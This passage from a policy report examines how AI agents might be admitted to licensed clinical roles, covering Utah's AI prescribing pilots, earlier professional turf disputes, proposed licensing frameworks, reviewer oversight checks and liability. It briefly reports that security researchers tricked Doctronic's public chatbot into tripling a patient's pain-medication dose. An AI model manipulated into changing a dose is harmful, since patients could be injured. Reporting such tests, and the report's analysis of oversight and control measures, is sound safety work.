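Planted errors, the seeded checks described earlier, are the simplest way to estimate *c*. Airport security uses them too, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. At one planted error per 200 cases, reaching that precision would take 20,000 cases, so a clinic would have to combine results from several reviewers. Planting errors more often would be quicker, but it would also make errors more common and reviewers more alert than usual. The system must withdraw each planted error before it can reach a patient, whether or not the reviewer catches it.

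Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. Blind second review of a random sample, as suggested for Doctronic, can find some of the others. Suppose reviewers who see the agent's decision agree with it 97% of the time, and those who decide blind agree 88% of the time. The nine-point gap may come partly from deference and partly from cases in which the agent's reasoning rightly persuaded the reviewer. A panel could read the cases on which the two reviews differed to tell these apart.

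The time a reviewer spends on each case is easy to record and can reveal that cases are being signed off unread. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. This measure catches only reviewers who are too quick to have read the file, because a slower one may have been doing something else. An institution could set a minimum based on how long a typical transcript takes to read and investigate reviewers who regularly fall below it.

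Override rates are harder to interpret, for the same reason as correction rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes tracking them as a safety measure but says they need testing first. They are most useful for comparing reviewers who receive similar cases. If most reviewers override 3% of decisions and one overrides 0.1%, the institution should check that reviewer's planted-error results. It should also have a blind panel judge a sample of the overrides, which is the only one of these checks that estimates *h*.

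*Augmentation or erosion?* also suggests regular audits of clinicians working without AI. Reviewers could decide some cases each month before seeing the agent's answer. This would reveal any loss of skill and give them practice that might prevent it.

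## Who judges the evidence when professions have a stake

Most people who know enough to judge whether an agent is ready for a reserved role either do that job or want to sell the agent. Practitioners usually gain when newcomers stay out, because less competition supports their fees. Regulators also depend on practitioners' expertise. Newcomers and vendors gain from admission, and they often hold the data. Both groups also pay for research, as they did for the studies of nurse anaesthetists, laser eye surgery and Google's AMIE.

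People with a stake in the outcome can still be right. British doctors who objected to physician associates faced growing competition for posts, but the Leng review agreed with them that associates should generally not see undiagnosed patients. A regulator that ignored everyone with a stake would have almost nobody to consult, so it needs a way to use these experts without letting them decide alone.

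### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

The leading American case on this problem is the Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). State law required six of the dental board's eight members to be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and eight of the ten people who served on the board during the dispute earned substantial fees from the service. By 2003, people who were not dentists were offering it for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices, and few mentioned possible harm to customers.

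A dentist ran the board's inquiry, and neither the dental hygienist nor the consumer member took part. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. It also suggested that malls consider expelling whitening kiosks. The non-dentists stopped offering teeth whitening, although the state's dental law did not mention it.

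The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a competition case against the board in 2010. It rejected the board's safety argument, citing "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists is safe. The Supreme Court had to decide only whether the board was exempt from competition law, as states generally are. It held, by six votes to three, that a board controlled by people who compete in the market is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not compete in the same market. An unused power to intervene is not enough. Utah's draft definition of meaningful review sets similar conditions for a clinician who checks an AI's output.

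The court was concerned that people in the dentists' position can easily confuse their own interests with the public's, though it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. At the hearing, Justice Stephen Breyer said he would rather have brain surgeons than bureaucrats decide who may practise brain surgery, but he later joined the majority. The ruling allows for both views by letting specialists stay on the board as long as someone with no practice to protect can overrule them.

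### The FTC's advice on nurses

A year before that ruling, FTC staff published a policy paper on advanced practice nurses, who include nurse practitioners and nurse anaesthetists. They advised state legislators to be cautious about proposals to limit these nurses' scope of practice, because even well-meant rules can deprive patients of the benefits of competition. West Virginia legislators later considered putting some of these nurses under the state's medical or osteopathic board, which would have made physicians the regulators of their own competitors. In a comment on the proposal, FTC staff urged the legislators to avoid restrictions that are not "narrowly tailored to address well-founded patient safety concerns".

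This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. A state that requires nurse practitioners to work within 75 miles of a supervising physician, as Missouri did, would need to identify the harm that distance causes and explain why a telephone call would not prevent it.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) objected to the FTC's involvement. ASA's *FTC releases policy paper on APRNs* (2014) describes a letter and a meeting in which it had already raised concerns about the agency's advice to legislatures and medical boards. The objection was predictable, since ASA's members compete with nurse anaesthetists. Still, the FTC's main job is to protect competition, not patients, and it tends to see restrictions as barriers.

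The FTC's rule suits nurses better than AI agents. Nurses had completed standard training and were backed by decades of trials, so it was fair to ask physicians for evidence of harm. The same rule would admit an AI agent with no record until somebody was hurt. A reasonable compromise would be to make the newcomer prove its case at first and shift the burden to the incumbents as good evidence builds up.

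### Dental therapists in Alaska and Minnesota

Dental therapists fill cavities and extract some teeth after much shorter training than a dentist's. New Zealand has employed them since the 1920s. In the early 2000s a tribal health organisation in Alaska sent students there to train, and they returned to treat people in remote villages that dentists seldom visited. In 2006 the American Dental Association and the Alaska Dental Society sued to stop them, arguing that the therapists were practising dentistry without a licence. The dentists lost the next year because federal law on tribal health care overrode the state's licensing rules, so the outcome did not depend on whether the therapists were safe.

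Evidence on safety came afterwards. Bolin (2008), in *Assessment of Treatment Provided by Dental Health Aide Therapists in Alaska*, reviewed the records of 640 procedures and found no significant difference between the therapists' irreversible treatments and similar ones by dentists. The review was too small to rule out a difference in rare complications. It appeared in the American Dental Association's journal, so the association was willing to publish a result that weakened its case. A 2018 study by Chi and colleagues found that communities where therapists spent the most days had more preventive care and fewer extractions. The communities may have differed in other ways, and some of the benefit may have come from having any provider there at all, but without the therapists those villages would often have had none.

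Minnesota authorised dental therapists in 2009, over the objections of many dentists. The law requires therapists to work under an agreement with a dentist and mainly to treat low-income or underserved patients. It also required an evaluation, and in 2014 the state's health department and dental board reported that therapists appeared to be practising safely and that most of their patients were from the intended groups.

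The rule about patients is hard to defend on safety grounds. Legislators should not have sent dental therapists to poor people first unless the therapists were safe, and in that case wealthier patients could use them too. The rule directs a scarce service to people who need it, but it also keeps therapists away from dentists' most profitable patients. An institution could easily make the same mistake with AI agents by starting them in clinics whose patients have the least choice and describing this as caution.

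### Washington's legal technicians

In 2012 Washington's Supreme Court created a licence for legal technicians, who could help clients with divorce and other family matters without a lawyer's supervision. Candidates had to take legal courses, pass exams and, at first, complete 3,000 hours of work under a lawyer. The state bar association ran the programme and largely paid for it, although many of its members disliked the idea.

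*Preliminary Evaluation of the Washington State Limited License Legal Technician Program* (Clarke and Sandefur, 2017) found that the technicians did competent work and that clients valued it. The evaluation was small because there were few technicians to study. In June 2020 a majority of the Washington Supreme Court nevertheless voted to close the licence to new entrants, citing the programme's cost and the small number of people interested. The roughly 40 people who already held the licence could continue to practise, which suggests that the court did not think them dangerous.

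The numbers were low partly because qualifying took years and the licence covered only one area of law. The court may have been right that the programme was poor value, just as auditors may have been right about the military's prescribing psychologists. But a profession can keep newcomers out without winning an argument about safety if it makes admission demanding enough and then points to how few have applied. Utah and Arizona nevertheless license similar practitioners.

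### The Utah dispute

Utah's argument over AI prescribing began when the medical board's members learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started in January 2026. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that Zach Boyd, the director of the state's AI office, attended their meeting on 19 March. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that several members objected to a company renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient, and that some were concerned about particular drugs on the list. Boyd told them that physicians could not opt out because the choice was the patient's. The chair, Alan Smith, said he feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

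On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately, "pending further discussion". They warned that patients who renew medicines without assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years", and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients. Eight signatories were doctors and three were physician assistants. The board's two public members and one doctor did not sign.

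The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) denied any financial interest and argued that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot now included many of their suggestions. It also pointed out that the board has only an advisory role, and objected that the board may issue such letters only through public meetings. The department separately told KUER that the law had not required it to consult the board.

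Other organisations then backed the board. On 13 May Public Citizen (2026), the advocacy group that had earlier criticised hospitals for failing to report doctors, supported suspension and wrote that the AI office should "defer to the professional judgment" of the board on medical questions. On 25 June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, asked the board to oppose unsupervised renewals until independent evidence supported them. In July, 11 organisations signed Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), which asked the federation to press other states' boards to oppose AI renewals. The signatories included a social workers' association and a health workers' union, so some also had jobs to protect.

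Meanwhile, the board and the AI office had begun to cooperate. On 21 May the Utah Medical Board voted unanimously in a public meeting to ratify its letter. The vote dealt with the state's procedural objection. Both public members attended and explained why they had not signed, though the minutes do not record their reasons. On 18 June the board met the AI office again, along with academics, the state medical association and the Federation of State Medical Boards. One board member, James Sutton, complained that the discussion had started with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". The board then set up an AI working group. The AI office says the group now meets with it regularly and comments on proposals before they are approved.

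By October the relationship had changed. Boyd said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that members of the medical board had helped develop the Nolla Health pilot. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two of the state's main health systems, had also signed on. Utah's medical profession is therefore not uniformly opposed.

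The board's best argument was that what the pilot would become mattered more than its current phase. Physician review made the first phase fairly safe, but the company planned to remove that review, and the people who understood what could go wrong had not helped decide when. The American College of Physicians made the case more precisely, writing that agreement rates do not show whether a system misses clinically significant problems, causes medication errors or treats disadvantaged groups worse.

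The state could fairly reply that suspending the pilot would have protected nobody from unsupervised prescribing, because there was none yet, and would have stopped the collection of the evidence critics wanted. If every existing profession could veto a supervised trial, some newcomers would never get the chance to prove themselves. The state seems to have been right not to suspend the pilot in April, but it should have consulted the board before launch, as the board argued, especially on the drug list, which the office later shortened.

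Some of the parties had taken different positions in the dental case, where Utah's attorney general joined a brief supporting the dental board and Public Citizen filed one against it. Neither has strictly contradicted itself, since a board may judge prescribing well even if it judges cheap teeth whitening poorly. But people's views on who should decide often seem to depend on what they expect the decision to be.

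The dental case also gives Utah little guidance, because it deals with boards that may be too restrictive. Critics worry that Utah's AI office is too keen to admit AI agents. The office's three objectives are fostering innovation, protecting the public and studying how people use AI. An agency with that mandate can supervise a self-interested medical board, but it needs outside supervision too.

### Laws that settle the question in advance

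Some legislatures avoid weighing the evidence case by case. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but not to make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include many therapists, supported the law.

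A law like this is simple to enforce and spares the state from arguing over data that only the vendor has. It may suit therapy, where harm is hard to detect and patients can be in crisis. But it makes evidence irrelevant until the legislature acts again. Earlier in 2025, Dartmouth researchers published a trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults. Those who used it for four weeks reported a substantially larger improvement in depression than those on a waiting list. The trial was short, staff monitored the conversations, and nobody compared the chatbot with a therapist, so it would be a reasonable basis for a supervised pilot but not for general release. The Illinois law does not provide for such a pilot. Meanwhile, residents can still discuss their depression with a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has tested as a therapist, as long as nobody offers it as therapy.

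Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy that only human beings can hold a medical licence, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). The policy would leave other routes open, such as a temporary waiver. The slides also mention a national coalition preparing bills for 2027 to create programmes like Utah's in other states.

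By contrast, a bill pending in the US Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill would remove the federal barrier to AI prescribing but leave the states and the FDA to decide what evidence to require and who judges it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Perrone reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services directly, an approach that the Cicero Institute, a think tank, promotes through a model bill.

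### Telling a safety objection from protection of territory

Nobody can read an objector's motives, but it is possible to examine the objection. Three questions are useful:

- Does it name a harm that someone could measure?
- Would any result satisfy the objector?
- Does the objector meet the standard that it wants to impose on the newcomer?

The dentists in North Carolina did badly on all three questions. Most of their complaints were about price, the board never said what evidence would change its mind, and it had no comparable figures for whitening by dentists. The same questions work, with a small change, for people who favour admission: they should name a measurable benefit and a result that would make them stop.

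**A measurable harm or benefit.** Utah's medical board named several harms, including missed side effects, drug interactions and patients left on the wrong treatment. It did not estimate how often they would occur, but researchers could count all of them. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) describes a more specific warning from security researchers, who had tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication. The Utah system has some separate safeguards, so the result does not directly apply to it, but anyone can repeat the attack on that system. The main benefit the state claims is better access, which can also be measured, for example by counting the days patients go without their medicine. The pilot has not yet produced convincing evidence of this benefit.

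It is unclear what result would change the medical board's mind, because its letter asked for further discussion, not for a particular finding. The American College of Physicians did better by asking for independent, peer-reviewed studies in varied real clinics, with reports of near misses as well as injuries. However, it also required that autonomous renewals come with "appropriate physician oversight". Evidence could satisfy the college if that means checking samples afterwards, but not if it means approving each renewal beforehand, because the renewals would then no longer be autonomous. Public Citizen wants a licensed clinician to meaningfully review each patient's circumstances, which rules out autonomous renewal however well the system performs.

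Public Citizen has no licence to protect, so its position isn't a defence of professional territory. Its objection is partly about accountability, which better performance does not address. Objectors who hold such a view should say so openly instead of asking for more data. Otherwise, a company could spend years collecting evidence that would never resolve the objection.

The state told the board that it could modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks, but the agreement does not specify what result would count as a failure. The numerical gates for Legion Health and Nolla Health are clearer, because outsiders would recognise a failure.

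The board argued that every refill calls for reassessment, but physicians do not have to prove that they reassess every patient, and nobody seems to have good figures on how often they do. Doctronic's first reviewers questioned 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, and it would help to know what share of an ordinary clinic's renewals they would question. The state could judge both by the same standard by mixing the two sets of cases, removing the names and asking independent physicians to review them. The board's objection would be much weaker if the reviewers questioned 15% of the clinics' renewals, while the case for keeping prior review would be strong if they questioned only 2%.

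The state and the company also have double standards. The state criticised the board for acting outside a public meeting, although it had approved the pilot without telling the board. It relied on a review by medical professionals, but KUER reports that the state's letter did not give their overall conclusions. Perrone reports that Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought permission from the FDA. Yet the company also needed a waiver from the state's rules on practising medicine. If the system counts as medical practice for the purposes of federal device regulation, it should face something close to the scrutiny that a doctor gets.

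### Mixed boards, independent evaluators and published data

Adding members of the public to a board is a popular remedy, but it does little when specialists greatly outnumber them. North Carolina's dental board had one consumer member out of eight, who took no part in the teeth-whitening inquiry. Utah's medical board has two public members out of 14. They withheld their signatures, which is encouraging, but they could not have outvoted the other 12.

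Dividing the work may be more effective than changing the proportions. Clinicians are best placed to say what could go wrong and how to detect it, while people with no stake can judge whether the results meet the agreed standard. The medical board already has a working system of staged supervision, and it could adapt parts of it for agents. At the meeting where it ratified its letter, the board approved a practice plan for a clinician on probation, whose supervisor reviews charts and reports back.

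Utah's working group is a start, though it has little power. *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a set of slides from the State of Utah, gives it the task of reviewing evidence and making recommendations to the medical board, which is itself only advisory. The board may also be short of time, since the state has asked it to help evaluate about 40 new proposals and it met only every month or two in 2026. The state's AI office has a separate advisory group with a wider range of interests. Its published members include university researchers, a pharmacist and a state legislator, but also a partner in a venture capital firm and the chief executive of a health AI company. Investors and executives can contribute useful knowledge if they disclose their investments and stay out of decisions that affect them.

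Independent evaluators can test the software and read thousands of decisions, which a part-time board cannot do. Utah's AI office will approve its new outside evaluators, but their independence will also depend on who chooses and pays them. An evaluator hired by the company it evaluates has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

There is good experimental evidence on this from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution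 limit, and the plants then reduced their emissions. Utah could do the same by collecting a fee from every company in its programme and assigning the evaluators itself. The office running the programme would still need someone outside it to recheck a sample of the evaluations, because it has an interest in its pilots succeeding.

Publishing the data costs less and lets each side's experts look for the other's mistakes. Utah already publishes its agreements and some summary results, but individual cases, with identifying details removed, would be far more useful. The American College of Physicians could then check whether the disputed renewals involved missed blood tests or just cautious reviewers, and Doctronic could show that physicians disagreed with one another on the same cases. The published data would still lack anything nobody recorded, such as what happened to patients after their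 renewals.

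## Trust frameworks for agents compared with the professional record

Utah negotiates a separate agreement with each company, so the evidence it requires varies between pilots. Several groups have proposed general rules instead. Some of these proposals would have governments license AI systems much as they license clinicians, and others cover agents in any kind of work.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

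In November 2025 Eric Bressman and three co-authors proposed a licence for generative AI in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They argued that the FDA's rules for medical software work best for a product that one manufacturer makes for one narrow task. A generative system can do many tasks. It may also combine one company's underlying model with another's fine-tuning and other companies' plug-ins, which leaves nobody clearly accountable for the whole. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the route they propose:

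1. The system passes tests of defined skills, the equivalent of national board examinations.
2. It works under supervision in accredited health systems, as a kind of residency.
3. A licence specifies which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy.
4. Each health system that wants to use it checks it locally and decides which of the licensed functions to allow.
5. The system retakes updated tests every year, and a board reviews its clinical results.

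The board could put a system on probation, require changes or revoke its licence, and it would keep a public database of disciplined models.

Local approval is the strongest part of this plan, because a system that did well in an accredited centre may do badly with another hospital's patients and equipment. Hospitals already apply the same reasoning to experienced surgeons. The yearly test is weaker, because a developer that updates its model every two months would release six versions a year, and five of them could reach patients without taking it. The plan also doesn't say how many cases the residency should include. In an editorial on the proposal, Rittenberg (2025) notes that a central regulator would probably still have to assess each model's dangers before anyone used it.

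Bressman has since argued more forcefully for national standards. Companies currently define their own benchmarks and persuade regulators to accept them. Bressman compares this to American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed how much medical schools varied in quality. Because Bressman later came to doubt board-style exams, the tests in the first step would have to cover more than knowledge.

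In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in *JAMA* for AI systems that do clinical work unsupervised. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The system would first have to match the median score of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed the cases. If it performed adequately, it would get a licence to do defined tasks in that clinic, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. The licence would expire after one or two years.

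To apply the median requirement, the examiners would have to release scores they now withhold, because they have reported only a pass or fail for the first step since 2022. Current models could probably reach the median easily, even though half of all human candidates score below it and most of those still qualify. Almost all the protection would therefore come from the supervised stage, and Bergman leaves the details of that to a new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. The expiry date is an improvement on a doctor's licence because it makes the developer prove its case again, whereas a medical board normally has to prove that something went wrong.

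Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies also want a national licence and are lobbying federal officials for it because separate approval in each state slows them down. A national standard would let regulators pool evidence from every site. But researchers could study independent nurse practitioners only because states changed their laws at different times, and they couldn't make the same comparison for AI if every state had to accept a federal licence on the same day. Bergman's plan would keep some variation between states, since they would still set scope of practice and supervision.

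Utah is considering licensing as one of four long-term options. In the version it outlined to its medical board, the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle enforcement. The other options are practice under a physician's oversight, structured clinical trials, and monitoring throughout a model's life.

### The Cicero Institute's model bill

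The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for states that want to license AI services themselves. ALEC, which circulates model bills among state legislators, has a *Clinical AI Services Act* with closely matching text, so versions may appear in many states.

The bill would license the company that runs a service and attach an autonomy level to the licence. L0 is a voluntary licence for AI that does not require one. L1 covers advice on critical or urgent conditions. An L2 system acts under a clinician who can intervene, and an L3 system diagnoses, treats or prescribes with no human involved in individual cases. These levels differ from Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, in which a level 3 agent still consults the user.

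The director of the state's licensing division would have 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide it. Successful applicants would get a provisional licence for at least two years, then a full one if their results met human benchmarks. The director could shorten the two years for a company that had clearly met the benchmarks.

A deadline is reasonable, because an existing profession can keep newcomers out by delaying them as well as by arguing against them. But if the director missed the bill's deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days, once it had sworn that it met the minimum requirements. Utah's draft rules do not accept that kind of default even for a single clinical decision. A regulator with a backlog like Utah's could easily miss the deadline.

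The bill also does not require a supervised stage. The director may require physicians to review some cases first, but a company can hold a provisional licence at L3, since the bill includes the wording that such companies must show to patients. The director may also cap the number of patients or limit a service to certain areas. Those limits would not apply to consenting patients in several "high-need" groups, if a physician refers them or vouches for their need. One group is people who live in areas short of health professionals. In its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic noted that all but five of Utah's counties have at least some areas with a shortage of primary care physicians. Another group is people with several chronic illnesses, for whom an AI's mistakes are likely to be most dangerous.

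Under the bill, the director makes the decisions and the board only advises, except that two-thirds of the board must agree before the director can adopt a rule or benchmark that materially restricts what licensed AI may do or creates a new barrier to entry. The director must also show in writing that substantial evidence of a safety risk supports the restriction and that nothing milder would work. The institute's summary differs from the bill in saying that the board must approve any restriction on AI by a two-thirds vote.

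The board would have nine members, and a restriction would need six votes, so any four members could block it. Four seats are for people with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI and administration, and the governor could dismiss any member at any time. Because no such vote applies to a rule that loosens the requirements, a lenient benchmark would need only the director's signature, while a demanding one would need six votes and a file of evidence. The institute calls this protection against turf wars, which the North Carolina dentists showed to be a real problem, but the bill has no equivalent protection against a state too eager to admit AI.

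Some of its other provisions are good. It would ban advertising during clinical conversations and require each company to act in the patient's best interest and to plan for transferring patients' data if it closed or lost its licence.

### Certificates, live permissions and trust by skill

Professional licences usually cover a person for years. Three proposals for agents in general would make permission narrower or shorter-lived.

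*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an "autonomy certificate", which states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent will not exceed the stated level. The body runs its own private tests before issuing it. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or working environment can invalidate the certificate, though renewal would be quicker after a minor change.

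This is the clearest rule on updates in any of the proposals, but a certificate would not show that the agent is good at its job. A hospital would learn from a level 4 certificate that the agent stops for approval before consequential actions, but not whether its proposals are sound. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent needing one simple approval may be about as dangerous as one needing none. That is a serious limitation if reviewers refuse only one dangerous command in seven, as they did in Anthropic's test of its coding agent.

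Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is still valid from whether it applies to present conditions. Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets and the market then crashes. The test results are still valid, but they no longer apply to the agent's situation. Shajari's system would automatically reduce the agent's authority, perhaps to smaller trades or to recommendations only, and could restore it when conditions returned to normal. A human sets a limit that the agent's authority cannot exceed.

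An agent may get permission for a trade and then leave it in a queue, so the system gives each state of the agent's authority a number. If the authority shrinks while the trade is waiting, the number changes, and the final checkpoint rejects the trade because it carries the old number. A pharmacy could use the same method to reject renewals that an agent approved just before a new safety warning about the drug.

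Licensing boards have nothing like Shajari's system, which lets an agent's authority lapse when it detects a change in conditions. Such a system would suit agents well. If a hospital had tested an agent only on adults, the agent's authority could lapse whenever a child's request arrived. But the system can respond only to changes it detects, and a human still has to decide how much evidence justifies how much authority. Shajari tested it only on a prototype connected to a simulated broker.

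*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) assigns an agent a separate level of trust for each skill. An agent starts a skill in "shadow", where it drafts actions but does not carry them out. At the next level, a human approves each draft. After that, the agent acts alone while humans check a sample, and finally it acts freely, subject to later audit. A sales agent could be fully trusted to judge whether a customer is worth pursuing but still be in shadow for negotiating contracts.

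Only a human can raise an agent's level, but a simple program can lower it after a serious decline in performance. The agent cannot edit its own level, and every change leaves a signed record. Larsen and Moghaddam would also have a department practise going back to its old tools before a second department adopts the system. This is sensible, because demotion works only if people can still do the job. They do not say what results should earn a promotion, a gap that the Digital Apprentice's correction-rate rule partly fills. Their main measure of a pilot's success is the time it takes to reach full autonomy, which would encourage managers to promote agents quickly, even with the checks they add on declines and reversals. Theirs is a position paper with no results from real use.

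Singapore's government launched a broader framework for organisations that use agents in January 2026 and updated it in May. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps: assess the risks and limit the agent's powers, make humans accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train users. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework is a useful checklist for managers, but a regulator could not use it alone to decide whether an agent should prescribe, because each organisation judges its own evidence.

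### The proposals side by side

| | Bressman licence | Bergman licence | Cicero bill | Autonomy certificate | Singapore | Continuous authorisation | Trust by skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit of permission** | Function, patients and autonomy | Scope in one setting | Company's service, with a level | Agent in one environment | Agent's tasks and powers | Action, within limits | Skill |
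| **Entry evidence** | Exams, supervised pilot | Median exam score, supervised cases | Human benchmarks | Autonomy case, private tests | Risk assessment | Evidence that applies now | Drafts, then approved actions |
| **Number of cases** | Not set | To be set | Not set | Not set | Organisation decides | Not set | Not set |
| **Independent judge** | Licensing board | Federal office | State director | Outside body | None required | None required | None required |
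| **Check on reviewers** | Guidance only | None described | None | None | Organisation decides | None | None |
| **Demotion** | Probation, suspension | Licence expires | Director may restrict or suspend | Certificate lapses after changes | Organisation decides | Automatic | Automatic after serious decline |
| **Updates** | Yearly retest | Monitoring, periodic renewal | Logs, no retest | Renewal | Organisation decides | Reassessed if they affect the evidence | No rule |
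| **Who pays for harm** | Clinician and institution, later the developer | Institution, at least partly | Company and its insurer | Not covered | Organisation | Not covered | Not covered |

None of the seven proposals specifies a number of cases. Some American states make the opposite mistake with nurse practitioners, requiring a fixed number of hours but no particular result. Utah's gates for Legion Health specify both a number of cases and a required result, so despite their faults they are more precise than anything in these proposals.

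The row on reviewers is the most worrying. Several of the proposals rely on a supervised stage, so supervisors would decide whether an agent advances. Yet none requires testing the supervisors with planted errors or a blind second review.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

If a physician approves an agent's bad decision, an injured patient can sue the physician and usually the employer. If no physician reviewed the decision, the patient might sue the clinic for using the agent carelessly or the developer for making a faulty product, although American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. An insurer may pay for any of them, up to the policy limit.

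Utah's agreements leave most of this open. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic preserves patients' right to seek any legal remedy from the company, and the Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's agreement does too. Doctronic also agreed to protect the two state agencies that signed the agreement against claims arising from its work. But the agreement does not settle whether a court should judge the AI by the standard of a careful physician. It requires the company to have adequate financial resources but sets no minimum level of insurance.

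The named prescriber is in an especially odd position, because the state's promise not to discipline that physician does not prevent a patient from suing. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* describes renewals as "physician-authorized", which is accurate while a physician approves each one. Once physicians only check samples, a prescription could harm a patient whose case the named doctor never saw.

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor (Fortune, 2026). But Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who criticised the pilot's launch, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether the company has a doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Courts may not be asked for some time, because Doctronic's terms send most disputes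 to private arbitration and rule out class actions unless the user opts out. An arbitrator can compensate one patient, but the decision usually stays private and does not bind anyone else. The state has told its medical board that it is updating the pilot's terms to clarify liability.

Bressman and colleagues would shift liability from supervisors to developers as an AI's autonomy grows. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions, and the developer for lower-risk functions that the AI performs more independently. This gives developers a reason not to seek promotion for an AI too early, since they would then be liable for its errors. But a clinician who approves hundreds of decisions a day will miss some errors however careful they are, and would be liable for faults that only the developer can fix. A developer that pays nothing before promotion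 also has less reason to fix them.

Medical Dialogues reports that a clear division of liability is also meant to help make AI insurance possible. Insurers would then have a financial interest in good evidence, but they would have little of it early on. Suppose a serious injury costs $500,000 on average. After 1,000 renewals without one, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the injury rate at 0.3%, so the expected cost could be as high as $1,500 per renewal. After a million renewals without one, that limit falls to $1.50. An insurer that sells a policy after the first thousand is relying on something other than the agent's record, such as comparisons with physicians or a low limit on what it will pay. A policy is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

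The Cicero Institute's bill would require a bond of at least $50,000 and insurance comparable to what human specialists carry, adjusted for the number of patients. Its example is $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, which are common limits for a single American doctor. If an agent decided a million prescription renewals a year and a fault harmed one patient in 10,000, it would injure 100 people, and $3 million would give them an average of $30,000 each. A doctor with the same fault who renewed 5,000 prescriptions a year would injure one person every two years, well within the same policy's limits. A state that adopted the bill should give the adjustment for scale much more weight than the example.

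The bill would also cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, except in cases such as gross negligence. Retired patients would lose most, because they have no lost wages to claim and take many of the long-term medicines that agents would renew. The cap would also reduce what companies pay for harm during the period when the least is known about their systems.

### Objections to treating an agent as a licensed professional

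Licensing works partly because professionals have something to lose, such as a career, which an agent does not have. Shajari points out that organisations trust employees with more power than they expect them to use, because employees worry about their careers and reputations and feel bound by professional duties. Public Citizen makes the related complaint that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equal accountability.

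One way to provide accountability for an agent is to license the company behind it, as the Cicero bill would. The bill requires a named official, a medical director, and criminal background checks on both and on anyone who owns 10% or more of the business. A company can lose its licence and its income, so it has good reason to prevent errors. But a large company can treat an occasional fine as a business cost more easily than a doctor who may lose a livelihood. Personal accountability is not very reliable for doctors either, given how many hospitals avoid reporting them. An agent's lack of personal accountability justifies making named people answerable for it and putting real money at risk, but it does not seem a strong enough reason to rule out licensing.

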